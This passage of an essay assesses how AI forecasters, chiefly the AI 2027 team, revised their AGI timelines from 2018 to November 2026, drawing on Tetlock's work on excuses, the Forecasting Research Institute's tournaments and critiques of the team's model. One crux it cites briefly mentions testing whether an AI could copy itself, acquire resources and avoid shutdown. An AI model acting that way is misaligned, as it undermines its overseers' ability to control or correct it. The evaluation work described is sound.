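- An unlikely shock from outside upset the forecast.
- It was the right mistake, because erring in the other direction would have been worse.
- The test was unfair, because its logic was flawed.
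- Politics is hopelessly unpredictable, so a miss says little about the forecaster.
- It was just bad luck.

Tetlock accepted that any of these defences can be true. A forecaster who says 80% should be wrong one time in five, and when she is, she can correctly say she had bad luck. Coups do sometimes fail by a narrow margin. He warned against treating all such replies as excuses made up after the event, and it would be a mistake to treat every defence on an AI forecaster's blog as proof that the forecaster is protecting a commitment.

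Tetlock was suspicious of these defences because of how people used them. Experts often asked for credit for their own near misses, but Collins reports that almost none gave the same credit to rivals whose predictions had nearly come true. Hedgehogs used the defences more than foxes did. Some forecasters who had begun the study confident in their abilities sounded by the end as if they thought forecasting was impossible. Tetlock also rescored the forecasts to give partial credit for near misses, and according to LeCompte, only implausibly generous credit closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes.

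In AI forecasting, the hardest defence to judge is that a prediction was wrong only about timing, because a forecaster's median date can move later simply because years pass without the event. She can fairly say that the event may still be coming if her earlier distribution gave later dates substantial probability, but if it put 90% on the years that have passed, she is disregarding her own forecast.

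Unlike the other defences, the right-mistake defence concerns which error would do more harm. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock gave the example of someone who had wrongly predicted that a country had weapons of mass destruction and said it was better to overestimate them than underestimate them. That may justify having taken precautions, but not having stated too high a probability, since a person can say "10%, and we should prepare anyway". The same applies to someone who warned of dangerous AI by a certain date and, when it didn't arrive, says that caution was sensible.

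Other experts said that the study's questions covered too short a period, and that the trends they had identified would prevail in the long run. Collins relays the objection that hedgehogs held very different ideologies, so only a few of them could be right about where the world was heading. AI strategists who appeal to the long run have the same problem. Some of them expect superintelligence and others expect current methods to stall, and both groups can keep saying that their predictions need more time.

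When experts across a whole field explain away their failed predictions, they may learn nothing from events. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) recalled the political advisers he had watched in the 1980s. Liberals were sure that Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives were sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. Gorbachev's rise and the Soviet collapse should have embarrassed both sides, but both explained away their wrong predictions.

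Many experts remembered giving what happened a higher probability than they actually had, and LeCompte adds that they remembered their rivals' forecasts as worse than they were. A strategist who says "I always thought 2027 was unlikely" may sincerely believe it even if it is false. A dated document is therefore much better evidence of someone's past views than their own recollection, even if they are honest.

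### When changing one's mind is also a mistake

Tetlock's experiments with scenarios suggest that people who revise more are not always reasoning better. Around the time of the Quebec referendum, he asked experts whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities for the possible answers added up to 100%, as they should. After he had them go through detailed paths by which it might or might not happen, with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions, their probabilities added up to 158% on average. Foxes did worst, at 209%.

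Experts found each path plausible once they had imagined it, and the foxes were better at imagining paths. When Tetlock made the experts bring their probabilities back to a total of 100%, the hedgehogs mostly returned to their first answers. The foxes didn't, and their accuracy fell to about the hedgehogs' level.

Imagining alternative outcomes had some benefit in a related experiment that Tetlock ran with the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow in 2001. Experts who worked through ways the Cuban missile crisis could have ended differently came to see its peaceful end as less inevitable, and those with a low need for closure shifted the most. The exercise is useful for someone who thinks history had to go as it did, but it becomes a hazard when the outcome is unknown, as with a detailed story about how AI will develop. Readers and writers of such a story may change their forecasts because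 they learned something from it, or only because they found it vivid. Frequent revision by a strategist who works mainly on scenarios is therefore weaker evidence of open-mindedness than it looks.

These results are averages over anonymous volunteers who had little at stake, so a reader can't use them to diagnose a particular person from a few public statements. Public figures may behave worse, since they are penalised for changing their minds, or better, since others can check what they said. Well-known forecasters may also be a skewed sample. Tetlock found that forecasters with more media prominence were more overconfident, and in the WNYC Studios interview he said that hedgehogs usually belong to political or theoretical movements whose members help them find excuses. We should therefore expect to hear the I-was-almost-right defence often from famous forecasters with loyal followers, though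 this only slightly raises the odds of bias in any one case.

### *When Prophecy Fails*

Many writers on failed predictions cite a more dramatic example than Tetlock's. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe.

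Neither the saucers nor the flood came. According to the psychologists' book, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Martin then received a message that God had called off the disaster because the group had spread so much light. Members who had avoided reporters now sought them out. The psychologists concluded that people who have invested heavily in a belief, and have fellow believers around them, may respond to disproof by believing more strongly and looking for converts. A year later Festinger set out the general theory, cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find conflicting beliefs uncomfortable and will change some of them to reduce the conflict.

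Kelly (2025) argues in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, using newly unsealed archives, that the book's central claims are false and that the psychologists knew it. He says that Martin recanted, her group broke up and the recruiting stopped. He also accuses the researchers of serious misconduct, including faking psychic messages. Riecken, one of the psychologists, posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the study. Critics of AI forecasters are tempted to compare them with Martin's group, but if Kelly is right, the book does not establish that growing enthusiasm after a missed date is a recognised sign of defending a commitment.

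The case against the authors' conclusion doesn't depend on the accusation that they lied. Their argument requires the group to have been secretive before the flood date and evangelising after it. Yet Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's leading followers, had sent out two press releases about the flood in August and September. He also lost his job at a university health centre shortly before the flood date, after trying to convert student patients. The main evidence for new zeal afterwards was that members talked eagerly to the press for a few days. Researchers also made up a large share of the people in the room, so nobody can say how the group would have behaved without them.

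Most later studies of other groups did not find the effect. Kelly cites a 1962 study of Pentecostals who did not start recruiting after the apocalypse they expected did not arrive. In a Baha'i group that researchers described in 1983, a failed prediction reduced membership, conviction and enthusiasm. Two studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed prophecies hurt their efforts to win converts.

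The Jehovah's Witnesses survived, and some scholars of religion have taken survival to be the usual outcome. In a companion paper, Kelly replies that these scholars were looking mostly at groups that survived, because groups that collapse leave less behind to study. He rechecked five cases that one influential review had offered as examples of survival. Two of the groups had disintegrated immediately, one had lost many members, and he could not verify what became of another.

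The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reported that not everyone thinks this overturns the older research. Kelly's archive concerns one group, and the theory of cognitive dissonance also rests on laboratory experiments that his findings don't affect. Some people do keep a belief after a prediction based on it fails, as Tetlock's experts did. But the stronger claim, that failure typically makes believers more fervent, no longer has much support. So if an AI strategist gets a date wrong, we can't assume they will become more committed to their view.

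The point about survivors applies to AI strategists too. People who lose confidence in a forecast often stop writing about it, while its defenders keep publishing. Anyone who judges a camp by its current members will overestimate how stubborn it was, because those who changed their minds have left.

### Forecasters who disagree about AI

Tetlock later helped to lead research on AI forecasts at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict events better. From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. They forecast threats to humanity and explained their reasoning to one another, with incentives to be both accurate and persuasive. By the end, the experts were much more worried about AI than the superforecasters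 were.

The institute then tried to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked jointly on the question instead of trading criticisms. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. During April and May 2023 they read each other's best arguments and discussed them with a moderator. The median expert spent 31 hours on this, and the median superforecaster spent 80.

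The two groups hardly changed their views. The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. In percentage points, the concerned group seems to have made nearly all the concessions, but the changes are closer in odds, which fell by a quarter for the concerned group and rose by a fifth for the sceptics. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 200 times as high at the end.

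The participants also looked for cruxes (questions whose answers would change their minds) that would be settled by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if an evaluator found this, and the concerned participants would become less worried if none did.

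To rank the cruxes, the researchers asked each person how likely an answer was and how it would change their forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of Eve, who puts the chance of AI doom at 3%. She sees a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030, but would still say 3% if it happened, so the question is useless as a crux for her. If the attack would instead raise her forecast to 10%, then by conservation of expected evidence its absence should lower her forecast to about 1.8%, and she would learn something from either outcome.

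Most cruxes were weak. By the participants' own numbers, even one of the best would be expected to close only about one percentage point of a gap of roughly 20. The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed little about what would happen by 2030. They disagreed more about the decades after that, and about more basic matters such as how heavily to weigh theoretical arguments against the rarity of disasters on this scale. Their forecasts were closer over a much longer period. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm within a thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period.

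Participants on both sides may have moved little because they were dogmatic, or because they mostly received arguments, many of them familiar, and few new facts. A person who has already taken an argument into account should not change her view when she hears it again. The later journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), refers in its subtitle to the limits of adversarial collaboration. One such limit is that it is hard to tell a stubborn participant from a well-informed one.

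The crux forecasts are more useful for that purpose because they are reputational bets in Tetlock's sense. If a sceptic said in 2023 that a yes from METR would triple her estimate, her estimate after a yes can be checked against that forecast. Outsiders can't do this for any named participant, because the institute published the individual data anonymously, but any strategist could publish the same kind of answers under his own name. If he says that nothing before 2030 would change his view much, then keeping that view until 2030 is no evidence of bad faith, though readers may reasonably ask why he expects to learn so little in the coming years.

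By 2025 the institute could score the short-term questions from its 2022 tournament. AI had advanced faster than either group expected. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the outcomes on three tests of AI systems and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
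| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on every row, but the four outcomes are far from independent. The same general improvement in AI drove all of them, so someone who underestimated it once would underestimate it four times. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the columns, and the result would favour the experts' picture of AI progress by about 65 to 1. Because they are not, the true figure could be nearer the 2 or 4 to 1 that a single row supports.

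That still counts against the superforecasters' view of how fast AI would improve. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, which also depends on how people and institutions respond. Across all the tournament's short-term questions, on AI and other subjects, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy and how worried they were about the long run. A sceptic of AI risk can correctly say in 2026 that the tournament hasn't refuted her, but if she also says she has nothing to revise, she is ignoring that she was wrong about how fast AI would improve.

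In 2025 the institute also started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys more than 300 specialists every month for three years. Because the panel returns to the same people, it can help show whether they revise their views. Separate surveys in 2023 and 2026 might differ only because different experts answered. When the panel repeats a question with the same deadline, it collects the repeated forecasts that Augenblick and Rabin's test of excess movement requires, from many forecasters at once.

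The panel's results can serve as a rough benchmark for a named strategist outside it. If several hundred specialists move towards earlier dates after a run of new models and he moves towards later ones, he should explain why. He may have a good reason. He might have expected even more from those models than the panel did, and specialists who read the same news and talk to one another can all make the same mistake.

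## The AI 2027 team's forecasts from 2018 to November 2026

The AI Futures Project has left a fuller record of its revisions than any other group of AI strategists. When newspapers misreported its forecasts in January 2026, it went through old public statements and survey answers and published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Reason on record |
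|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Inferred from his 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Inferred from a rise to 40%, with no reason given |
| November 2020 | 2030 | None |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None |
| December 2022 | 2027 | None, though he had recently joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between benchmarks and real work; a slowdown in pretraining |
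| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Events running slower than the scenario |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | None given separately |

| When | Lifland's median | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Agreed with published estimates by Holden Karnofsky; assumed that people in AI safety lean towards early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | AI did much better on the MATH and MMLU tests than he had forecast |
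| January 2024 | 2038 | Half remembered: probably fast progress, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Half remembered: partly time spent among people with earlier dates |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the team's model; high scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model's dates for automated coding |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; METR's trial in which AI slowed developers down |
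| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | Practically unchanged |

The largest changes in Kokotajlo's table have the weakest support. Lifland, who compiled the history, inferred the first two medians from answers about 2040. The November 2020 figure is Kokotajlo's date for a "point of no return", which may not be when AGI arrives. Some of the apparent twenty-year jump during 2020 may therefore come from a change in what he was forecasting.

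After that, his median stayed at 2027 for about two years. A median should drift later as years pass without the event, so keeping it at 2027 amounts to an update towards faster progress, though a small one if he had put little probability on 2023 and 2024.

Lifland's reasons are more useful to an outsider because most of them rest on something that could have come out differently. If he had overestimated progress on MATH, for example, his date should have moved later. But four of his revisions since December 2024 came at least partly from the team's own models. Those models are built largely from the team's guesses, so the team can learn from them what its guesses imply without learning anything new about AI.

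In April 2025, the model's two versions had medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder (SC), a somewhat harder milestone than the Automated Coder (AC) that later replaced it. Lifland's own SC median was 2030, partly because he thought the model's reasoning might be confused or might leave something out.

### The year in the title

Lifland told AXRP that the team kept the story in 2027 partly because moving it to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. He thought the title had helped to focus readers on the date more than the team had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the median forecast. He also thought that many readers had moved in the right direction, towards believing that AGI could come soon. The title therefore helped the team spread a message it wanted to spread, which is a reason to hold the team to the title more strictly.

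When the dates moved later, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the team as "backpedaling" from a prediction that AI would probably automate coding by 2027. The AI Futures Project complained about the confusion of mode with median. It also complained that the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post had attributed the dates on the front page of the new model's website to Kokotajlo, although the page was labeled as using Lifland's settings.

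The mode had moved later by less than the median had. Lifland told AXRP in early 2026 that the most likely year for both him and Kokotajlo was still around 2028 or 2029, a year or two later than at publication.

The team accepted part of the blame, admitting that it "didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently", and switched the website to Kokotajlo's settings. On 22 November 2025, it had also added a note to the scenario's website explaining that 2027 had been the modal year at publication and that the medians were "somewhat longer". The note came before the January headlines, so it was not a response to them, but it came more than seven months after publication, when most of the scenario's readers had already visited the site. The critics were right that the presentation invited a misreading, but wrong to treat the whole distance between 2027 and the new median as a change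 of mind.

### titotal's critique of the model

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the calculations behind the scenario's dates. The simpler of the model's two versions extended METR's trend in time horizons until AI could do coding tasks long enough to count as an SC. In 45% of its simulations each doubling of the time horizon was easier than the one before, so that growth was faster than exponential. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction d of the time before it, the total time for endlessly many doublings is:

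T + dT + d²T + … = T ÷ (1 − d)

With the team's typical values of 4.5 months for T and 0.9 for d, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, even before the model allows for AI speeding up research. The formula doesn't include the starting horizon, so the result is the same whether an AI can do 15 minutes of work today or 15 nanoseconds. titotal thought this showed that something was wrong with the curve.

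The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because a weaker AI would be at an earlier and slower part of the same curve. It also gave a reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth. METR measures task length by how long people take, so an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches.

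This is a reasonable argument that growth must speed up eventually, but it doesn't settle when. The date depends heavily on d, which nobody has measured. Lifland tried to estimate it by asking himself how much harder one jump in task length was than another, without first working out what his answers implied. Comparing hours with weeks gave about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. With the same first doubling, the formula above puts the infinite horizon 64 months away if d is 0.93 and 15 months away if it is 0.7.

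titotal's other main finding was a bug. The model assumed that AI sped up research by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 by the time of an SC. Halfway between them, the code used the geometric mean of those two figures, about 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the mean only to the part above 1, which gives 0.87, for a speed-up of 1.87. The published model therefore had AI accelerating its own development far too early, and fixing this alone moved the median nine months later.

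The corrections, along with fixes for errors that another critic, Peter Johnson, had found and some small fixes of the team's own, moved this version's SC median from August 2027 to November 2029 on Lifland's settings. The chance of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid each critic $500 under a bounty scheme and called corrections of this size normal in a young field. They may be, but checking the arithmetic moved the median 27 months, about as far as Kokotajlo's own median moved over the whole following year of bad news.

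Lifland had already forecast 2030, and the corrected model produced a result close to that. This supports his decision to distrust the model, but it also suggests that the published calculations did not explain well why he held his view.

titotal pointed out that a curve of rising time horizons on the scenario's website did not come from the model, although Kokotajlo and Alexander had compared new AI systems with it and reported encouraging results. Much later the team found an error in the curve's code, which made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. The team apologised and published a corrected graph. It added that the faulty curve had been higher in 2025 than the model's central path, so the comparison had understated the evidence for early dates. The team seems right about the direction of the error, but a reader in 2025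 couldn't have known it.

The critic titotal thought the team had given too much weight to faster-than-exponential growth, but after more thought the team decided it had given too little. Lifland told AXRP that he now put about 90% on it. He also said that his belief that growth would eventually speed up was "not really sensitive to the past data". His candour is useful because readers can see which part of the forecast another year of ordinary results will not change.

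The team still ended 2025 with later dates. The AI Futures Project attributed much of its new model's three-to-five-year shift to lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. Eleven months later, the size of that speedup surprised the team.

### Grading the scenario

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 with a multiplier for the pace of progress. A score of 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario predicted valuations of $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI reached $500 billion by October, about six months after publication instead of two, so on this measure progress was at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

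Other predictions did better or worse:

- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.
- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the story had AI rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.
- METR's time horizons rose at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the team's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve on the website.

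The time-horizon result is hard to score because the faulty curve was the one the public saw, but the team could fairly say that this curve never represented its model.

Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated a single figure by averaging within categories such as compute and revenue and then combining the categories. They did this to keep one subject from dominating, since seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. Depending on the kind of average, progress had been 58% to 66% as fast as in the scenario, which they summarised as 65%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They chose the method that made their scenario look worse, even though scoring predictions after the results are in makes it easy to favour oneself.

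In AI 2027, the fast period begins at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, those 21 months of events would take about 32 months, so the fast period would start in late 2027 and, by the same calculation, end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff and got a range from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

They also went through the story's text and judged most of it on track. These judgements are weaker evidence. They admitted that one passage described things that were already true when they published it. In the story, the leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they now thought the real lead was zero to two months. A reader complained in the comments that they hadn't named the company they thought was leading.

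By August 2026 the estimate had risen from 65%. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put reality at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on the metrics and how they were combined, and Kokotajlo used about 75% in his own reasoning. Faster progress probably explains part of the rise, but the team had also dropped old predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025 and for compute in late 2025. Dropping the benchmark predictions, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, would tend to raise the estimate, while dropping the compute predictions, which were mostly on schedule, would tend to lower it.

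The 70% to 90% figure leaves out expired predictions, which makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now. Judging the forecasters calls for a separate score that includes those predictions, because one that failed in 2025 is still evidence of how accurate they are.

The story had China's government consolidating its AI projects by the middle of 2026. In the August update, the team conceded that this had apparently not happened. It also judged that the leading American companies had not reached the level of security described in the story.

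### Two hard cases

The scenario's prediction of how much AI would speed up AI research scored badly in both gradings because the team came to think it had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, before the story began. By its revised estimates, AI was helping about as much at the end of 2025 as the team had originally thought it was helping at the start of the year.

To illustrate the difficulty with invented figures, suppose the story had the speed-up growing from 1.2 to 1.4 during the year, and the forecasters later decide that it grew from 1.05 to 1.2. There was then no progress from the original starting point of 1.2, but the growth of 0.15 was 75% of the predicted 0.2. A team that wanted a better grade could have corrected the starting point and counted only the growth. The AI Futures Project said that the revised estimate made the idea of a "pace" less natural here, but that reality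 was behind schedule on this measure, and counted it as behind.

A remaining concern is that the forecasters graded their own prediction and supplied much of the measurement themselves. METR's early trial found that AI slowed developers down, while Anthropic's staff reported that it doubled their coding speed. Because these results differ so much, the estimate depends a great deal on which source the forecaster believes.

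The forecast of public attention to AI is a less favourable case for the team. In the scenario, the team had tied this prediction to a particular survey, which had shown no rise by August 2026. The team called this its biggest predictive error, but wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier.

This resembles the complaint Tetlock's experts made when their forecasts failed, that the test was unfair. The team's complaint may well be correct, and they did leave the failure on the record. But people who doubt a measure only after it goes against them will end up relying on measures that support their views. Revenue had supported the scenario, and the team did not similarly question whether revenue was a good sign of progress. Their complaint would have been much more persuasive if they had named a replacement survey and a new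 number in August.

### Three revisions in 2026

The team moved its dates earlier three times in 2026, but the headline milestone changed along the way.

| Published | AC | SAR | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Medians: Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | | Medians: Kokotajlo December 2030, Lifland January 2035 |
| April | Medians: Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | | Both medians about 1.5 years earlier |
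| August | Medians: Kokotajlo November 2027, Lifland January 2030 | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 | |
| November | | All authors: likely during 2027 | Authors range from 35% to 65% before 2028 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues said coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. METR had revised its measurements, new models had continued the fast trend, and both forecasters now thought time horizons doubled about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

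That last change was a matter of judgement, and it could account for as much as a third of his 18-month revision. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months per doubling. Opus 4.6 was also a new data point on the trend, so he was using the same model as evidence about both the speed of progress and the distance left. That may be justified, but it risks counting one impression twice.

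The team also gave some weight to the fact that AI company researchers were still repeating their predictions of early automation. They added that if nobody at the companies had expected an AC by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then. Counting the opposite observation as evidence against early automation respects conservation of expected evidence. The weight should still be small, because people with a stake in early automation would probably repeat their predictions whether or not they were right.

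By August the team trusted time horizons less, since nobody knew what horizon an AC would need. The August update added two methods, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift, which the team preferred. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one, the part of the speed that AI adds, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift needed for an AC at 20, and the doubling time at five months. The added part must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The full model also accounts for AI speeding up its own progress, and it gave him an earlier date.

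All three methods gave similar dates for the AC, which made the authors "somewhat more confident". They admitted in a footnote that their existing views might have unconsciously biased their choice of parameters. They had tried to choose the parameters before looking at the results, though Lifland had looked at the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift figures. This seriously qualifies their added confidence, because methods that depend on guesses by the same people can agree just because those people hold similar views.

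Their forecasts for AC also remained very wide. Lifland's 10% and 90% dates were June 2027 and October 2070, and those of Brendan Halstead, the third author, were January 2027 and January 2050. Kokotajlo's range was much narrower, with a 90% date of April 2030.

### The November surprise

On 10 November 2026, five days after the METR report appeared, Lifland and colleagues published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". They inferred from METR's estimates that AI had sped up overall progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, a level the *AI 2027* scenario reaches five months later. Less than three months before the update, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

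The team replaced its forecast with several rough ones. If AI's research taste kept improving at its recent rate, with no further acceleration, SAR would arrive in July or September 2027. Most of the other simple methods gave late 2027, and one based on staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The team also kept the August model but discarded every simulated future that did not match the new evidence. In the futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, the median date for SAR was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May made the median later.

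Filtering simulations in this way applies Bayes' rule within the model, and it is right if the model is right. But a result that was very unlikely under the model is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster has 70% trust in a model that gave the result a 4% chance, and thinks some unspecified alternative would have given it a 20% chance. After seeing the result, her trust in the model should fall to about 32%, yet the simulations that remain after filtering all come from that model.

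The team seems to have seen this, since it used the simple extrapolations alongside the filtered model and looked for the cause of the error. It considered wrong parameter values and flaws in the model's structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. The new dates still depended on some version of the team's understanding of how AI speeds up research, which the team knew had failed a test.

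The surprise also casts doubt on the December 2025 revision, in which the team assumed less of this acceleration. If the November figure is roughly correct, the original scenario was more accurate on this point than the more careful model that replaced it, which would show that a forecast can become less accurate even when it is revised for good reasons.

Two outside commentators doubted the update. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR had measured nothing about the step from SAR to TED-AI. His objection applies directly to the team's 35% to 65% for TED-AI before 2028, which depends on a theory of what happens after AI automates its own research. The update's title is also more definite than that range, as the title *AI 2027*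 was more definite than the forecasts behind it, although this time the probabilities appeared near the top.

### How the record does on the four tests

The team has been good at writing down its predictions in advance since April 2025, but was poor at it before then. Outsiders could find the bug in its model because the code was public, and the August forecast was precise enough that it looked wrong by November. The older medians are mostly reconstructions, so their long slide from 2070 to 2027 is of little use for judging how Kokotajlo responds to evidence.

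It is harder to judge whether Kokotajlo responds equally to good and disappointing news, but his revisions since publication have gone both ways. Nine months of mostly disappointing news moved his AGI median about two and a half years later, though some of that shift would have come from the passage of time alone. A few months of good news then moved it about a year and a half earlier. The November change may have been the larger one when measured in odds. Lifland told AXRP in early 2026 that Kokotajlo gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. A rise from 20% to between 35% and 65% multiplies the odds by two to seven. However, the later forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so some of the rise may not reflect a change of mind about the technology.

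In 2025 the team published later dates and was mocked for months. A forecaster who was only protecting the year 2027 would have had little reason to publish them. Mowshowitz thought that many of the November revisions, including the team's, corrected a failure to take in what the companies had been saying for months. If he is right, the team was too slow to return to its own scenario, which counts against the accusation that it was attached to it.

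The case that the team is defending a commitment is stronger for its beliefs about how AI will develop than for its dates, which it changed in response to evidence. Through every revision, the team has kept the belief that progress will eventually outpace an exponential trend and that AI will then improve itself quickly. By Lifland's account, past data has little to do with the first part. The team may have kept these beliefs because they are right, and nothing observed by November 2026 had refuted them, but its willingness to move its dates is not evidence that it would give them up.

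The team has done less well at keeping its definitions stable. It replaced SC with AC, turned to SAR and assumed no slowdown, all of which make its published dates harder to compare. However, it announced these changes and defined AGI as TED-AI throughout its history of median forecasts.

The team voluntarily graded its 2025 predictions, but the most important ones fall due between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027, so its response to passed deadlines has hardly been tested. In the scenario, the leading company earns $55 billion a year and is worth $2.5 trillion by 2026, AI speeds up research on AI software by a factor of 1.9 by the end of that year, and a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. The November update makes a miss harder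 to excuse, because everyone who wrote it now says that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development down.

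## Dated predictions and what followed when the dates passed

Most of the AI 2027 team's important dates are still in the future, but other strategists chose earlier ones. Elon Musk expected AI to outdo any person by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei thought AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025, and OpenAI set itself a goal for September 2026. Gary Marcus, a sceptic, has graded his own predictions for 2024 and 2025.

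### How to judge a passed deadline

A reader needs the prediction's exact wording, its due date, the forecaster's stated confidence, the outcome, and the forecaster's first public comment afterwards. The wording should come from a transcript or the original text where possible, because retellings often drop qualifications. Confidence matters because a forecaster who hedged should sometimes be wrong. The first comment is more useful than later ones, which may be answers to critics.

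That comment usually belongs to one of five classes:

- Concession: the forecaster says the prediction failed.
- Claim of success: the forecaster says it came true.
- New date: the forecaster repeats the prediction with a later deadline.
- New meaning: the forecaster says the words referred to something narrower or easier than readers had supposed.
- Silence: the forecaster keeps discussing the subject without mentioning the prediction.

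The class of response alone doesn't settle whether someone is learning from the miss. A claim of success may be correct, and a concession shows little if the person carries on exactly as before. But the reader can use the class to decide what to check next. If the person sets a new date, the reader can check whether the old forecast left room for it. If the person gives the prediction a new meaning, the reader can check whether anyone offered that meaning before the deadline.

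Silence about a failed forecast is hard to prove, because public figures talk constantly in interviews, podcasts and posts, and an admission of error in the second hour of a podcast may never reach a newspaper. Some people also withdraw a forecast before it falls due and see no reason to mention it again. A workable rule is to count silence only when someone makes a new forecast of the same thing without mentioning the old one, since a correction would naturally go there.

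Vague claims can't be scored. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu checked the forecasts of Zitron, a widely cited critic of the AI industry, and came across a Reddit post that scored him wrong for predicting OpenAI's collapse within 12 to 24 months. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu thought Zitron was wrong about nearly everything else, but left this prediction out because a company that can't cover its costs must do one or the other. Leaving it out was fair to Zitron, but a forecaster who is vague most of the time will then have a short record, and possibly a good one, so an audit should report how many claims it excluded.

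### Musk's successive dates

Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, quotes Musk's best-known forecast from an interview livestreamed on X. The wording of his other forecasts comes from Gizmodo (2025); Lokmat Times, in *Elon Musk forecasts AI will be smarter than all of humanity*; Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*; and Mehta (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*. The earliest comes from AGIRecord, a site that collects such predictions and credits this one to a New York Times interview.

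| Said | Forecast | Due | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
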